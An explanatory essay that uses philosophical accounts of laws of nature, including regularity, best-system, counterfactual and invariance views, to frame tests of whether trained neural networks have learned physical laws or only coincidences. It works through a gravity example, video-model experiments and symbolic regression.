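# Philosophical accounts of laws of nature as tests of what a neural network has learned

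## What separates a law of nature from a coincidence?

A law of nature is a general truth about how the world behaves, such as Newton's law of gravitation or the principle that no signal travels faster than light. Science also relies on general truths that nobody counts as laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives the regularity of the ocean tides and the expansion of the universe as examples, since scientists think these need some stronger ground. Philosophers have long disagreed about what distinguishes laws from other general truths. Neural networks, computer models that learn from examples, can predict the behaviour of many physical systems, but it is often unclear whether a network has learned the law behind its data or only a pattern that happens to fit them. Each philosophical account of laws implies a way to test which it has learned.

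### The gold sphere and the uranium sphere

The standard example is a pair of sentences. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), takes it over from Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel:

1. Every solid sphere of enriched uranium is less than a mile across.
2. Every solid sphere of gold is less than a mile across.

As far as anyone can tell, every sphere of enriched uranium is less than a mile wide, and so is every sphere of gold. Physics explains why the first statement is true. Enriched uranium contains a raised share of uranium-235, whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, the chain reaction sustains itself. For nearly pure uranium-235, that takes a ball well under a foot across, so nobody will ever build one a mile wide. (Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and a lump of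 the bare metal cannot sustain a chain reaction at any size, so versions of the example that say only "uranium spheres" are a little loose.) Accepted science allows a mile-wide ball of gold, though the earth does not hold that much gold and perhaps no planet does. Van Fraassen is willing to call the first statement a law, "if only a little law". The second is an accidental generalisation, a true universal statement that is not a law.

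Calling something a law of nature implies that it is true, and van Fraassen treats this as a point of logic that every account must respect. But some true generalizations are only coincidences, so truth alone cannot separate laws from coincidences.

Generality looks like a better candidate. "Everyone here is seated" may be true, and one could say it isn't a law because the word "here" restricts it to a single room. But the gold sentence covers all the gold there is, was or will be. Restriction to a place may not disqualify a law either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Galileo's rule that bodies in free fall on Earth accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared as a possible law.

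A stricter notion of generality still doesn't separate laws from coincidences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists five conditions that it says all parties accept as necessary. A law is a factual truth rather than a logical one, holds at every time and place, contains no proper names, makes a universal or statistical claim (which rules out "stars exist"), and has the conditional form "if anything is an F, then it is a G". Galileo's rule mentions Earth, so it fails the ban on proper names, and the two encyclopedias disagree on this point. The gold sentence meets all five conditions. So does "no river is a river of cola", which is presumably true of the whole history of the universe but which nobody wants to call a law.

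The wording doesn't separate laws from coincidences either. Even a claim about one person can be put in the form "all ... are ...". As van Fraassen points out, "Peter is honest" is logically equivalent to "everyone who is identical with Peter is honest". The two sphere sentences differ only in the name of the metal. Callender (2023), in *Humean Laws of Nature*, makes the same observation and adds that it left the logical positivists, who had few tools beyond the form of sentences, with a puzzle they could not solve. They had hoped to pick out a class of "lawlike" sentences by form or meaning and then define the laws as the true ones among them.

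Van Fraassen also argues that agreement with data cannot, on its own, favour a law over a coincidence. Suppose someone measures ten thousand gold balls and finds each of them under a mile wide. These measurements fit the claim "all gold balls are under a mile wide" and the stronger claim "it is a law that all gold balls are under a mile wide" equally well, because the stronger claim predicts nothing more about the measurements. This matters for learned models because the usual training of a network aims at agreement with data.

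### Four accounts

On the regularity account, a law is a pattern that holds without exception. Dretske (1977) rejects this view in *Laws of Nature*. He describes its popular form as the claim that the fundamental laws are true universal statements of unlimited scope that use only qualitative terms, with no reference to particular places or things. Anyone who holds this view strictly has to count the gold sentence as a law.

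The best system account, developed mainly by the philosopher David Lewis, requires more. Its core idea, as Bhogal explains in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, is that the laws are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity and informativeness, which Lewis called "strength". Some versions also count the theorems that follow from the axioms as laws. Quantum theory is a good candidate for inclusion in the best system, and the uranium sentence plausibly follows from it together with truths about what uranium is. The gold sentence would have to be an extra axiom, making the system less simple while adding very little information.

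A third account defines laws using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had things gone differently. In *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, Lange (1999) holds that a statement is a law if and only if it would still have held under any supposition that is consistent with the laws. If a billionaire had wanted a mile-wide ball of gold, the gold sentence might well have been false, but the uranium sentence would have been true however much money anyone spent.

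James Woodward's account replaces the question "what if things had been otherwise" with something closer to laboratory practice. In *Laws* (2018), he defines laws as generalisations that remain invariant under various sorts of changes, or that show a certain independence from background conditions. The changes that count most are interventions, in which someone sets one variable from outside and alters the others only through it. Unlike the other three properties, invariance comes in degrees. A relation might survive changes of temperature but fail under changes of pressure, so the sensible question is over what range it holds. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, he presents this as an advantage, because the generalisations of biology or economics can then explain things without being exceptionless.

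### Summary or government

These accounts draw on an older dispute about whether laws summarise events or govern them. Lewis, who took the first view, pictured the world as a mosaic of particular facts about what happens where and when, with no necessity built in. Philosophers call this the Humean mosaic, after David Hume, though the name may be unfair to him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent scholarship makes a convincing case that Hume believed in natural necessity and doubted only that we could explain how we come to know of it. On the first view, laws are patterns in the mosaic or ways of describing them, and there is nothing to a law beyond what happens. On the second, things happen as they do because the laws require it.

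David Armstrong's theory shows the appeal of the governing view. He held that a law that Fs are Gs is a relation of necessitation between two properties, F-ness and G-ness. This explains why the size limit is a law for enriched uranium spheres but a coincidence for gold ones, since being enriched uranium necessitates being under a mile across and being gold does not. Van Fraassen asked what this relation is, and why its holding between two properties should guarantee that every individual F is a G. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not explain the guarantee. Armstrong later replied that the relation is causation, which on his view connects types of event as well as single events. Whether that helps depends on how well one understands causation between types.

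If laws only summarise events and nothing makes events regular, their regularity looks like an enormous coincidence. Galen Strawson compared it to a screen on which a true randomising device sets the colour of each pixel ten times a second, yet a film appears of a woman coming into a house and putting a kettle on. Bhogal, a self-described committed Humean, thinks this objection looks fatal unless Humeans can develop a proper reply, and he finds none of the current replies easy to develop. The summary view also seems circular. Laws help to explain why a struck billiard ball moves, but if laws are summaries of events, including that movement, then the movement seems to help explain itself. Barry Loewer replies that there are two kinds of explanation: the mosaic of events explains the laws as parts explain a whole, while the laws explain events scientifically. Critics doubt that these can be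 kept separate.

Each side has also accused the other of assuming its conclusion. Opponents of the summary view describe pairs of imaginary worlds that match in every event but have different laws. In *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, Beebee (2000) objects that two such thought experiments work only for readers who already think that laws govern, and she denies that governing is part of the concept of a law. In *The Governing Conception of Laws*, Emery accepts this but argues that laws do govern, because this follows from a principle scientists use to choose between theories, given a plausible link between theory choice in science and in metaphysics.

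No experiment on a network will settle whether laws govern events or only summarize them, because the network's outputs are themselves events, and a governing law and a perfect summary would predict the same ones. The dispute does affect what a good result shows. If laws are the best summary of the facts, a model that attained that summary would have the laws. If laws govern, the model's summary would be at most good evidence of them. The regularity account treats laws as summaries, as does the best system account in the form its defenders usually hold. Lange denies that laws reduce to the mosaic of particular facts. Woodward's definition, as it stands, is compatible with either view.

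### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants in it. Numbers go in, for instance the distance between two bodies. The network multiplies them by some of its constants, adds others, and passes each result through a fixed curve. A further layer may do the same to those results, and at the end a number comes out, for instance a predicted force. Here is a very small network with one input *r*, one output and fifty units in between:

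f(r) = c + v₁ tanh(a₁r + b₁) + v₂ tanh(a₂r + b₂) + ... + v₅₀ tanh(a₅₀r + b₅₀)

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. The constants a, b, v and c are the weights, though some writers call b and c "biases". This network has 151 weights, while large networks have billions. Nothing in the formula concerns forces or distances, and with other weights it could approximate a tide table.

Before training, the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training requires examples, each of them an input xᵢ paired with the right output yᵢ, and a score for how badly the network does on them. That score is the training loss. A common choice is the average squared error over the n examples:

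L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The computer works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, then fixes the weights to give a trained network. This procedure rewards a low loss rather than a law as such, and a designer who also wants simplicity has to add a term for it.

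A low training loss is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because a network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples, including their random errors, and still do badly on new ones. This failure is called overfitting. Callender remarks in a footnote that machine-learning tools for discovering laws sometimes return ones "no human being would ever use or want", and he suspects overfitting in many of these cases. Engineers usually guard against it with held-out data, which are examples from the same source and range as the rest that they keep out of training and use only to score the finished network. A good score on these examples means that the network has learned something that holds beyond the particular examples it trained on.

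Data from outside the training range test a network more severely than held-out data from within it. If every example in a dataset has a distance between 1 and 2, so do the held-out examples, and training puts no direct pressure on the network's output at a distance of 5. The output there depends on the network's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to settle on when the data leave the choice open. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), a paper about the automatic search for explicit formulas, similarly concludes that the machine-learning methods competing with such a search can predict accurately within the domain of their training set but very rarely yield scientific insight.

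Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained network, usually on fewer examples and often for a different task. Training starts from the existing weights, and the engineer may let all of them change or hold most of them fixed. How quickly the network learns the new task, and what it then gets wrong, can be a clue to what it had learned before.

In this report, a test is a procedure that a network could fail. Asking whether a network "understands" gravity is not a test until someone specifies an outcome that would show it does not. Unless noted otherwise, the tests examine only which outputs a network gives for which inputs, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs for every input get the same result.

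### The force example

It helps to have a case small enough to check by hand, in which the right answer is known in advance. Take a source of mass M = 1 that attracts a second body, also of mass 1, at a distance r. In suitable units the force on the second body is

F = 1/r²

With the masses and the gravitational constant set to one, Newton's law of gravitation gives a force of 1/r² at distance r. An experimenter measures this force at 1,000 evenly spaced distances from r = 1 to r = 2, about 0.001 apart. Each reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true force falls from 1 at r = 1 to 0.25 at r = 2, so the typical error rises from 1% of the force to 4%. The source has a mass of 1 in every measurement.

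Four models compete to describe these data.

- Model A is a table of the measured values: 1,000 distances and, beside each, the force that the experimenter read off there, error included. It has no entry for any other distance.
- Model B is the least-squares cubic, meaning the polynomial of degree three whose average squared error on the data is smallest. Without noise it would come out close to 5.06 − 7.01r + 3.58r² − 0.64r³, and the noise typically shifts each coefficient by a few per cent.
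- Model C is the formula 1/r².
- Model D is the formula M/r², which takes the mass of the source as a second input.

Model B is the most like an ordinary trained network of the four. Its form is flexible and has nothing to do with gravity, and fitting adjusts its four coefficients, like weights, to minimize the loss. The 151-weight network above, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, would give another smooth curve through the same points. Models C and D have no fitted parameters. Because M equals 1 in every measurement, they make identical predictions at every distance in the data.

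## Is it enough that a network's predictions are never wrong?

The regularity account holds that a law is just a pattern without exceptions. The matching test for a network is to check its predictions on held-out data, the test engineers already run most often.

### Laws without necessity

David Hume argued that experience shows how things are but never that they must be so, which left later empiricists with a problem. Regularity theorists respond by defining laws without appealing to necessity. In the 1950s, the philosopher A. J. Ayer attributed the difference between a law and an accidental generalisation to people's attitudes, such as their readiness to rely on the generalisation in new cases, rather than to the facts that make it true.

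Swartz (1995), in *A Neo-Humean Perspective*, also does without attitudes. He holds that the five formal conditions all parties accept as necessary are also sufficient. His main argument is that propositions are true because of how the world is. "Snow is white" is true because snow is white, and the sentence has no effect on the snow. If laws governed, electrons would have their charge because a law required it, and a special class of propositions would make the world conform to them. Swartz regards this picture as a remnant of the belief that God spoke and nature obeyed. In his entry for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that no experiment could reveal the necessity his opponents want, because an experiment can show at most a pervasive regularity.

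### Too many laws, and too few

Critics reply that these conditions count too many statements as laws. Karl Popper's example is the moa, an extinct flightless bird of New Zealand. One moa lived longer than any other, say to the age of twelve, so "no moa lives beyond the age of twelve" is true of every moa. Suppose this moa died of an infection, and a hunter had shot its healthy brother, which hatched an hour after it, ten minutes before it died. Without the hunter, the brother would probably have lived longer and broken the record. The statement meets every formal condition, but it is true only because the hunter shot the brother.

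Statements about things that don't exist cause a similar problem. "All unicorns are unmarried" is true because there are no unicorns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the "vacuously true" statements that nobody counts as laws. But excluding every vacuously true statement would also exclude Newton's first law, which describes bodies on which no force acts, because there are no such bodies.

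Requiring laws to be true without exception also seems to exclude too much. Newton's law of gravitation gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and many other textbook laws are approximations. Swartz accepts this. He distinguishes physical laws, which are exactly true whether or not anyone knows them, from the scientific laws people write down, nearly all of which are known to be false. His account covers only physical laws. It allows laws about chances, since "half of any sample of radium decays within 1,600 years" also describes a pattern.

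Swartz accepts that the sentence about the moa is a law. Critics object that this makes too many things physically impossible. If a meteor had destroyed all life in 1900, no aeroplane would ever have flown, so on the regularity account powered flight would have been impossible. The critics think the engineers trying to achieve it would merely have failed. Swartz replies that "physically impossible" means only "never happens, anywhere", and that the paradox arises when critics read a stronger sense into the phrase. The reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it gives up the distinction between a law and a coincidence that holds everywhere.

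### Turning the account into a test

We can read a trained network as a universal statement. The network in the force example amounts to the claim "if two unit masses are a distance r apart, the force between them is f(r)". To test the claim, an examiner compares the network's predictions with measured values on held-out cases. The network passes if every prediction is within a stated tolerance of the measured value.

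The test allows a tolerance because measurements contain errors and networks rarely give exact answers. A test that demanded exact truth would fail every network, and Newton's laws as well. The examiner has to fix the tolerance in advance, since almost any network passes if it is wide enough. One can also penalize errors by their size, in bits, instead of drawing a line between success and failure.

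A single clear failure refutes the claim, provided the measurement was sound. A run of successes supports much less. Suppose the network actually fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a test of n cases would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after 300 cases without a failure, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the network fails on less than 1% of such cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications.

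The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, the error rate that a law without exceptions requires. Getting it down to one in a million takes three million cases without an error. The bound also assumes that the examiner did not choose the network for its score on those same cases, so it no longer applies if someone trains fifty networks and reports the one that passed.

The most important restriction is that the bound covers only "such cases", meaning cases drawn in the same way as those in the test. In the force example, a network that gives a force of 7 at every distance above 2 can pass the test without an error. As with the sentence about unicorns, nothing in the sample contradicts its predictions for those distances.

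### A cubic that passes

In the force example, we can take 300 new readings at random distances between 1 and 2, with the same measurement error as before (a standard deviation of 0.01), and set the tolerance at 0.05.

Model C, the formula 1/r², fails only if a measurement error exceeds five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million readings. Model D passes whenever C does. Model B, the fitted cubic, is slightly wrong at most distances. When it is fitted without noise, its mean squared gap from 1/r² over the range is 0.0000071 (a root-mean-square gap of about 0.0027). The variance of the force over this range is 1/24, or about 0.0417, so the cubic's R², the share of that variance its predictions account for, is 1 − 0.0000071/0.0417, or about 0.9998. The gap is largest at r = 1, about 0.010, and even there the cubic fails only when the measurement error exceeds four standard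 deviations in the wrong direction, roughly once in 30,000 readings. B and C will almost certainly both pass, and the same bound of 1% then applies to each.

A more sensitive comparison can tell B from C. Over 1,000 new readings, C's average squared error would be about four standard errors lower than B's. But this works only because a cubic cannot fit the curve closely enough. A degree-five polynomial fitted to the same noisy data misses the true curve by about 0.0008, and the same comparison would usually fail to distinguish it from 1/r².

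Model A, the table, makes no predictions at new distances, so it cannot be scored there. Suppose it is extended to predict the entry for the nearest distance it contains. The difference between that entry and a new reading combines two measurement errors and has a standard deviation of about 0.014. This difference exceeds the tolerance about once in 2,500 readings, so the table has a nearly 90% chance of passing on all 300. A list of stored cases with a rule for finding the closest one can therefore pass the test.

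### Moving balls

A large experiment on video suggests that some networks work in roughly this way. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks to continue short simulated videos of moving balls. In the simplest scene, one ball crosses the screen, and the law to be learned is that its speed stays constant. The network generates the rest of a 32-frame video from the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed.

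In training, the balls had speeds between 1 and 4 units and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. The researchers tested the networks on new videos from the same ranges, and on videos with speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, radii outside the training range, or both. They scored each video by the average gap between the generated ball's speed and the correct one. Even the simulator's own videos score about 0.010, because measuring speed from pixels is imprecise.

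| Network | Speed error inside the training range | Speed error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own videos (best possible score) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 90 million weights, 3 million training videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million weights, 3 million training videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned on this task | 0.051 | 0.908 |

The 310-million-weight network is nearly as accurate as the measuring method allows inside the range, but its error is about 35 times larger outside it. More data didn't help much. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, the 90-million-weight network's error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. Stable Video Diffusion, a public model already trained on internet videos, had larger errors both inside and outside the range.

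Further experiments suggest that the networks imitate the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained a network only on very slow and very fast balls. When they showed it a ball of medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained speeds. If the gap between the trained speeds was small, the network usually generated the speeds in between correctly. Another network, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn round. The researchers attribute this to a reversed training video being the closest match.

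The networks did better with new combinations of familiar things. In a harder set of scenes, four objects chosen from eight types fell and collided. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations physically wrong when the networks had trained on 6 of the 70 possible combinations, and 10% when they had trained on 60. Because errors remained, this result shows the benefit of wider sampling more than the discovery of a law.

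### Later video models

These were small networks and cartoon scenes, and newer results on realistic video are more mixed. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated continuations of real scenes with what actually happened. The paper found that Sora, Runway and four other models had severely limited physical understanding, which was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. According to *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), which repairs the benchmark's prompts and scoring, developers now target the benchmark, and some methods optimise for it directly. High scores from those methods are weaker evidence of physical understanding, for the same reason as with the fifty networks above.

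Changing the scene can reveal errors that don't appear in ordinary footage. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a test that removed the ground from under objects, a change that never occurred in training. A fine-tuned version of the video model Cosmos often left the objects hanging in the air. The researchers' own model, which explicitly represents the scene in three dimensions, produced stable and plausible motion. The size of the gap deserves some caution because the researchers were testing their own system against a rival.

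Other results suggest that networks don't always fail outside their training range. *ViDecide* (2026) tested video models on puzzles larger than any they had trained on, such as box-pushing puzzles with four or five boxes after training on at most three. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none, while models that generated each frame from the ones before solved between 32% and 51%. Kang and colleagues' networks processed all the frames together, so their failures may be partly due to that design, though the result may not carry over from puzzle rules to laws of motion.

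*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) describes a video model that learned a nonlinear law of swinging motion although its training score contained no term for physics. The nonlinear terms accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training data. But the success was uneven. When the test began with an object released from rest at 60°, the video model Wan made it swing, while another, Hunyuan, left it motionless. An average score over many videos could hide this kind of failure.

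### Everything red is a ball

Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments resembles the case of the gold and uranium spheres. They trained a network on videos of red balls and blue squares, in which "everything red is a ball" and "everything moves at constant speed" were both true without exception. No held-out video from the same source could have shown which was a law of the simulated world and which was an accident of what the researchers had put in it. When they then showed the network red squares and blue balls, it turned the squares into balls and the balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases.

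A regularity theorist can reject the sentence about red things as false, because the world contains red squares and a test that included them would refute it. Wider sampling can expose any coincidence confined to the training data, but not one that holds everywhere, like the limit on the size of gold spheres, because such a coincidence has no exceptions. A network may therefore predict with near-perfect accuracy, as one trained on planetary orbits has, and still rely on a coincidence of this kind, however many cases the examiner adds.

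## Must a law belong to the simplest strong summary of the facts?

Checking more cases can never reveal that a regularity without exceptions is a coincidence. The best system account instead classes a true regularity as a coincidence if it does not belong to the most economical description of everything that happens.

### From Mill to Lewis

John Stuart Mill started this tradition in 1843. He assumed that nature contains many true generalisations and reserved the name "law" for the few from which the others follow. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, note that Mill took no position on why nature is regular at all. Frank Ramsey defended a similar view in 1928 and gave it up a year later. David Lewis revived it in 1973 and revised it over the next two decades.

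Lewis's version compares descriptions of the world by how simple and how strong they are. Each description is a deductive system, which consists of some sentences (the axioms) and everything that follows from them logically (the theorems). Only systems whose sentences are all true are compared. In *Lite Best Systems Theories*, Sider measures a system's simplicity by the simplest set of axioms that implies the whole system, so stating a theory in a long-winded way does not make it less simple. Strength is how much the system says about the world.

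Simplicity and strength are each easy to achieve alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can make a system strong by including every truth as an axiom, or simple by having only the axiom that 2 + 2 = 4. The best system has the best balance of the two, and the laws are the regularities among its axioms and theorems. It may also contain particular facts, such as a planet's position at some moment, but these are not laws because they are not regularities.

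Lewis changed some details over time. In 1973 he said that a law belongs to every system that ties for best. In 1983 he required the axioms to use only words for "natural" properties, so that nobody could shorten a system by inventing convenient words. By 1994 he wrote of a single best system, the one with "as good a balance as truth will allow".

### Unicorns, moas and planets in a line

The best-system account treats the moa as it treats the gold sphere, whose size limit would need its own axiom. No compact system of biology implies that moas die by the age of twelve, and an axiom about one extinct bird would lengthen the system while adding very little information. The account also avoids the problem with powered flight, because even if the meteor had struck, the best system would not have implied "no aeroplane ever flies", and flight would still have been physically possible.

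Requiring a law to belong to the simplest strong summary separates vacuous laws from other vacuous truths without a special rule. In a Newtonian world, the first law of motion would belong to a short, highly informative set of axioms, even though no body is free of forces. "All unicorns are unmarried" would lengthen a system and add nothing of interest.

However, some regularities that nobody calls laws seem to make a system much stronger and only slightly less simple when added to it. The Stanford entry reports this objection from the philosophers Tim Maudlin and John Roberts, who point to facts that depend on how the universe began, such as the planets of our solar system all orbiting in nearly the same plane.

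Dorst (2018), in *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, gives a sharper version, which he credits to James Woodward and Ned Hall. In his example, a universe contains only a solar system whose planets obey Kepler's laws exactly. Kepler's laws, together with one short sentence giving the planets' positions at a moment when they happen to line up, fix the whole history of this universe. The added sentence is not a regularity, so it is not a law. But the enlarged system implies the exact path of every planet, and these paths are regularities, so Lewis would have to call them laws.

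### Whose idea of simplicity?

Lewis took his standards of simplicity, strength and balance from the ones scientists use to choose between hypotheses about the laws. Dorst describes this as turning the rules for finding laws into the definition of a law. This is attractive because scientists prefer simple theories, and it is hard to explain why the truth should be simple. If being a law is partly a matter of belonging to a simple system, the preference seems to need no further defence.

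*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) denies that the account guarantees simple laws in this way. It treats simplicity as a basic guide to the laws that needs no further justification, whatever one thinks laws are. The denial seems right, because the definition guarantees only that the laws are as simple as a good balance between simplicity and strength allows. If the facts were messy enough, even the best system would be complicated.

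According to Sider's *Accept no substitutes*, the theory is only a schema until someone fixes particular measures of strength, simplicity and balance. In his seminar notes, Sider considers fixing them by the practice of physics departments on Earth in 2023. He finds the result unacceptable because the laws of nature should not depend on the habits of university departments in a given year.

### Strength first

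Roberts and Woodward doubt that scientists trade simplicity against strength in the way Lewis supposed. Roberts uses the same Keplerian solar system and compares two descriptions of it, one consisting of Kepler's laws alone and the other adding an equation for the path of each planet. On Lewis's account, one has to decide whether the extra information is worth the extra length. Roberts argues that scientists never face this choice. The two descriptions are compatible, since the longer one implies the shorter, so a scientist would only ask whether there was enough evidence to accept the longer one, and would not reject a well-supported addition because it spoiled the balance.

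Woodward argues that scientists such as Newton and Einstein put strength first and use simplicity only to choose between theories that are already strong enough. He quotes Einstein, who wanted the basic elements of a theory to be as few and simple as possible "without having to surrender the adequate representation of a single datum of experience". If that is how science works, a theory that fails to cover the data cannot make up for it by being simple, as it could if simplicity and strength were freely traded off.

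The objection matters because Lewis defended his account partly by arguing that it fits with science. In *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off*, Linnemann and Michels (2025) accept that scientists demand a minimum of strength but deny that this rules out a trade-off. They support this with examples from symbolic regression, a computer search for an explicit formula that fits a table of numbers.

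### The Pareto front

Their first step is to say what a trade-off is. Let S be the set of candidate systems, and let v₁(s) and v₂(s) be the simplicity and strength of a system s, with higher numbers better. A system s weakly dominates a system t if

v₁(s) ≥ v₁(t) and v₂(s) ≥ v₂(t), and at least one of these inequalities is strict.

In other words, s is at least as good as t on both virtues and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system weakly dominates:

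P = {s ∈ S : no t ∈ S weakly dominates s}

Suppose four systems have these scores for simplicity and strength: (9, 2), (6, 7), (5, 6) and (2, 9). The system at (6, 7) is both simpler and stronger than the one at (5, 6), so (5, 6) is not on the front. The other three form the front. Moving between any two of them improves one score and lowers the other.

Choosing a single winner requires an exchange rate. One way to set it is to score each system by

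U = J × simplicity + (1 − J) × strength

where J lies between 0 and 1. With J = 0.9 the winner is (9, 2), and with J = 0.1 it is (2, 9). Linnemann and Michels object that any particular J builds in an unjustified preference. They conclude that Lewis was wrong to expect one best system. Ties are the normal result of a trade-off, and other philosophers had treated them as special cases.

They then propose to reduce the number of winners by counting as best only the systems on the front that are as simple as possible without losing too much strength. In the example, moving from (2, 9) to (6, 7) gains four units of simplicity and loses two of strength, while moving from (6, 7) to (9, 2) gains three and loses five, so the front bends at (6, 7). The middle system also wins for every J between 1/3 and 5/8, which includes equal weights for the two virtues, and a sharper bend would widen that range.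 So people who disagree a good deal about how much simplicity matters can still choose the same system if it lies at a sharp bend.

On this view, a scientist who insists on strength has a strong preference within the trade-off, and requiring a minimum strength helps to choose between systems that would otherwise tie. Linnemann and Michels add that the minimum can vary. Someone working on the most fundamental theory may accept almost no loss of strength, while someone studying a less fundamental subject may accept more. This answers Woodward's claim that a minimum excludes a trade-off, but, as they acknowledge, it makes what counts as a law depend on context.

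### Two formulas for kinetic energy

Their main illustration comes from Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, who describe a program for symbolic regression. The user supplies the data and a list of basic functions. The program trains a neural network on the data and then runs numerical experiments on the network to break the problem into smaller ones. To check whether kinetic energy is a function of mass multiplied by a function of speed, for instance, it can take the network's outputs for two masses and two speeds. If the energy does split up in this way, three of the outputs determine the fourth:

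f(m₂, v₂) = f(m₁, v₂) × f(m₂, v₁) / f(m₁, v₁)

When the outputs pass a check like this, the program looks for a formula for each part separately. The basic search tries formulas in order of increasing complexity and keeps only those more accurate than every simpler one. The remaining formulas form a Pareto front of simplicity and accuracy.

Udrescu and colleagues measure both simplicity and fit in bits. The formula m × v × v / 2 uses six symbols from a stock of four (m, v, × and /), at log₂ 4 = 2 bits each, and the number 2, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, for a total of 13.6 bits. The length of an error in bits grows with its logarithm, so an error of 1 takes about 30 bits and an error of a thousandth about 20. A wildly wrong reading therefore adds only a little more than a moderately wrong one, and a few bad readings do not pull the fit away from the right formula.

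Given data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, speed and the speed of light, the program found a front of four formulas. Two of them sit at sharp bends. One is the classical formula mv²/2. The other is Einstein's formula, which also holds for bodies moving at close to the speed of light:

mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

As Linnemann and Michels read the graph, accuracy rises from the simplest formula to the second, barely changes from the second to the third, and rises sharply from the third to the fourth. They conjecture that laws are the formulas at the bends in the graph, where simplifying further would sharply reduce accuracy, and that a rich enough set of data can contain several laws.

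Four formulas on one graph are weak evidence for a claim about laws in general, and Linnemann and Michels call their conjectures tentative. The graph's scale runs down to errors of about one part in a billion, so a computer probably generated the data from Einstein's formula. If so, that formula had to fit perfectly, and nothing more complicated could improve on it. The bend at mv²/2 is more interesting than the bend at Einstein's formula, because mv²/2 stands out even though it did not produce the data.

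The data also affect where the bends lie and whether they appear at all. At low speeds, Einstein's formula exceeds mv²/2 by a fraction of about ¾v²/c², which is 0.75% at a tenth of the speed of light and far less at the speed of any aircraft. If the data covered only slow bodies and had ordinary measurement errors, the second bend would vanish. Similarly, when Udrescu and colleagues added noise to their data, the best formula became less accurate until it was no better than simpler approximations.

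Other successes of symbolic regression start with a lot of physics already in place. Linnemann and Michels describe researchers who built the general framework of mechanics into a network's structure and then recovered a particular law within it, as Lemos and colleagues did with a network trained on planetary orbits. Linnemann and Michels doubt that such methods can yet find anything as complicated as the equations of general relativity.

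### Is curve-fitting a good model of lawhood?

Linnemann and Michels's example depends on an analogy between Lewis's competition and the fitting of formulas to data. The analogy fails at several points.

Two equally accurate formulas can differ in strength. In the force example, Model C (1/r²) and Model D (M/r²) are equally short and equally accurate on the data, where M is always 1. But Model D covers sources of every mass, while Model C covers only sources of mass 1. If both are true, Model D is stronger, and Lewis would prefer it. A program that scores formulas only on their accuracy on the data would score the two equally.

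Lewis also admitted only true systems, while symbolic regression compares approximations. The formula mv²/2 is at least slightly false of every moving body, so it could not be an axiom of any system he admitted. Someone could replace it with a true statement, such as that kinetic energy is within 1% of mv²/2 for bodies slower than a tenth of the speed of light. But that statement is longer, and it already follows from Einstein's formula.

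Woodward's objection to the analogy concerns the reason for valuing simplicity. He takes as his example the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fitted curves:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted constants and L is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting curve (the probability density, for continuous measurements). A lower score is better. (Linnemann and Michels's preprint omits the second 2 in the formula.) Extra constants always help a curve to follow the data, including its random errors, so the term 2k adds 2 to the score for each constant. In the force example, a polynomial of degree five has six fitted constants and 1/r² has none. Fitting the noise lowers the polynomial's −2 ln L by about 6 on average, but its six constants add 12. The polynomial therefore scores better than 1/r² in only about one set of data in sixteen.

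The Akaike criterion's penalty for complexity guards against overfitting, which is a danger when the data are a noisy sample. Lewis's systems cover all the facts, so there are no new data for an overfitted system to get wrong, and the usual reason for preferring simplicity disappears. Woodward adds that the Akaike criterion is meant to improve predictions, whereas Lewis wanted a good balance of simplicity and strength for its own sake.

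Linnemann and Michels give two replies about overfitting. First, even a complete set of observations could contain mistakes, and a law should survive their correction. Second, laws have to work for parts of the universe as well as the whole, and a summary that fits one part too closely, including the accidents of how that part began, will do badly on others. They take the second idea from Michael Hicks, whose version of the account includes it. They admit that the two trade-offs still differ in what they measure and what they are for. A Humean who wants support from symbolic regression has to change the account so that it values accuracy for the sake of prediction.

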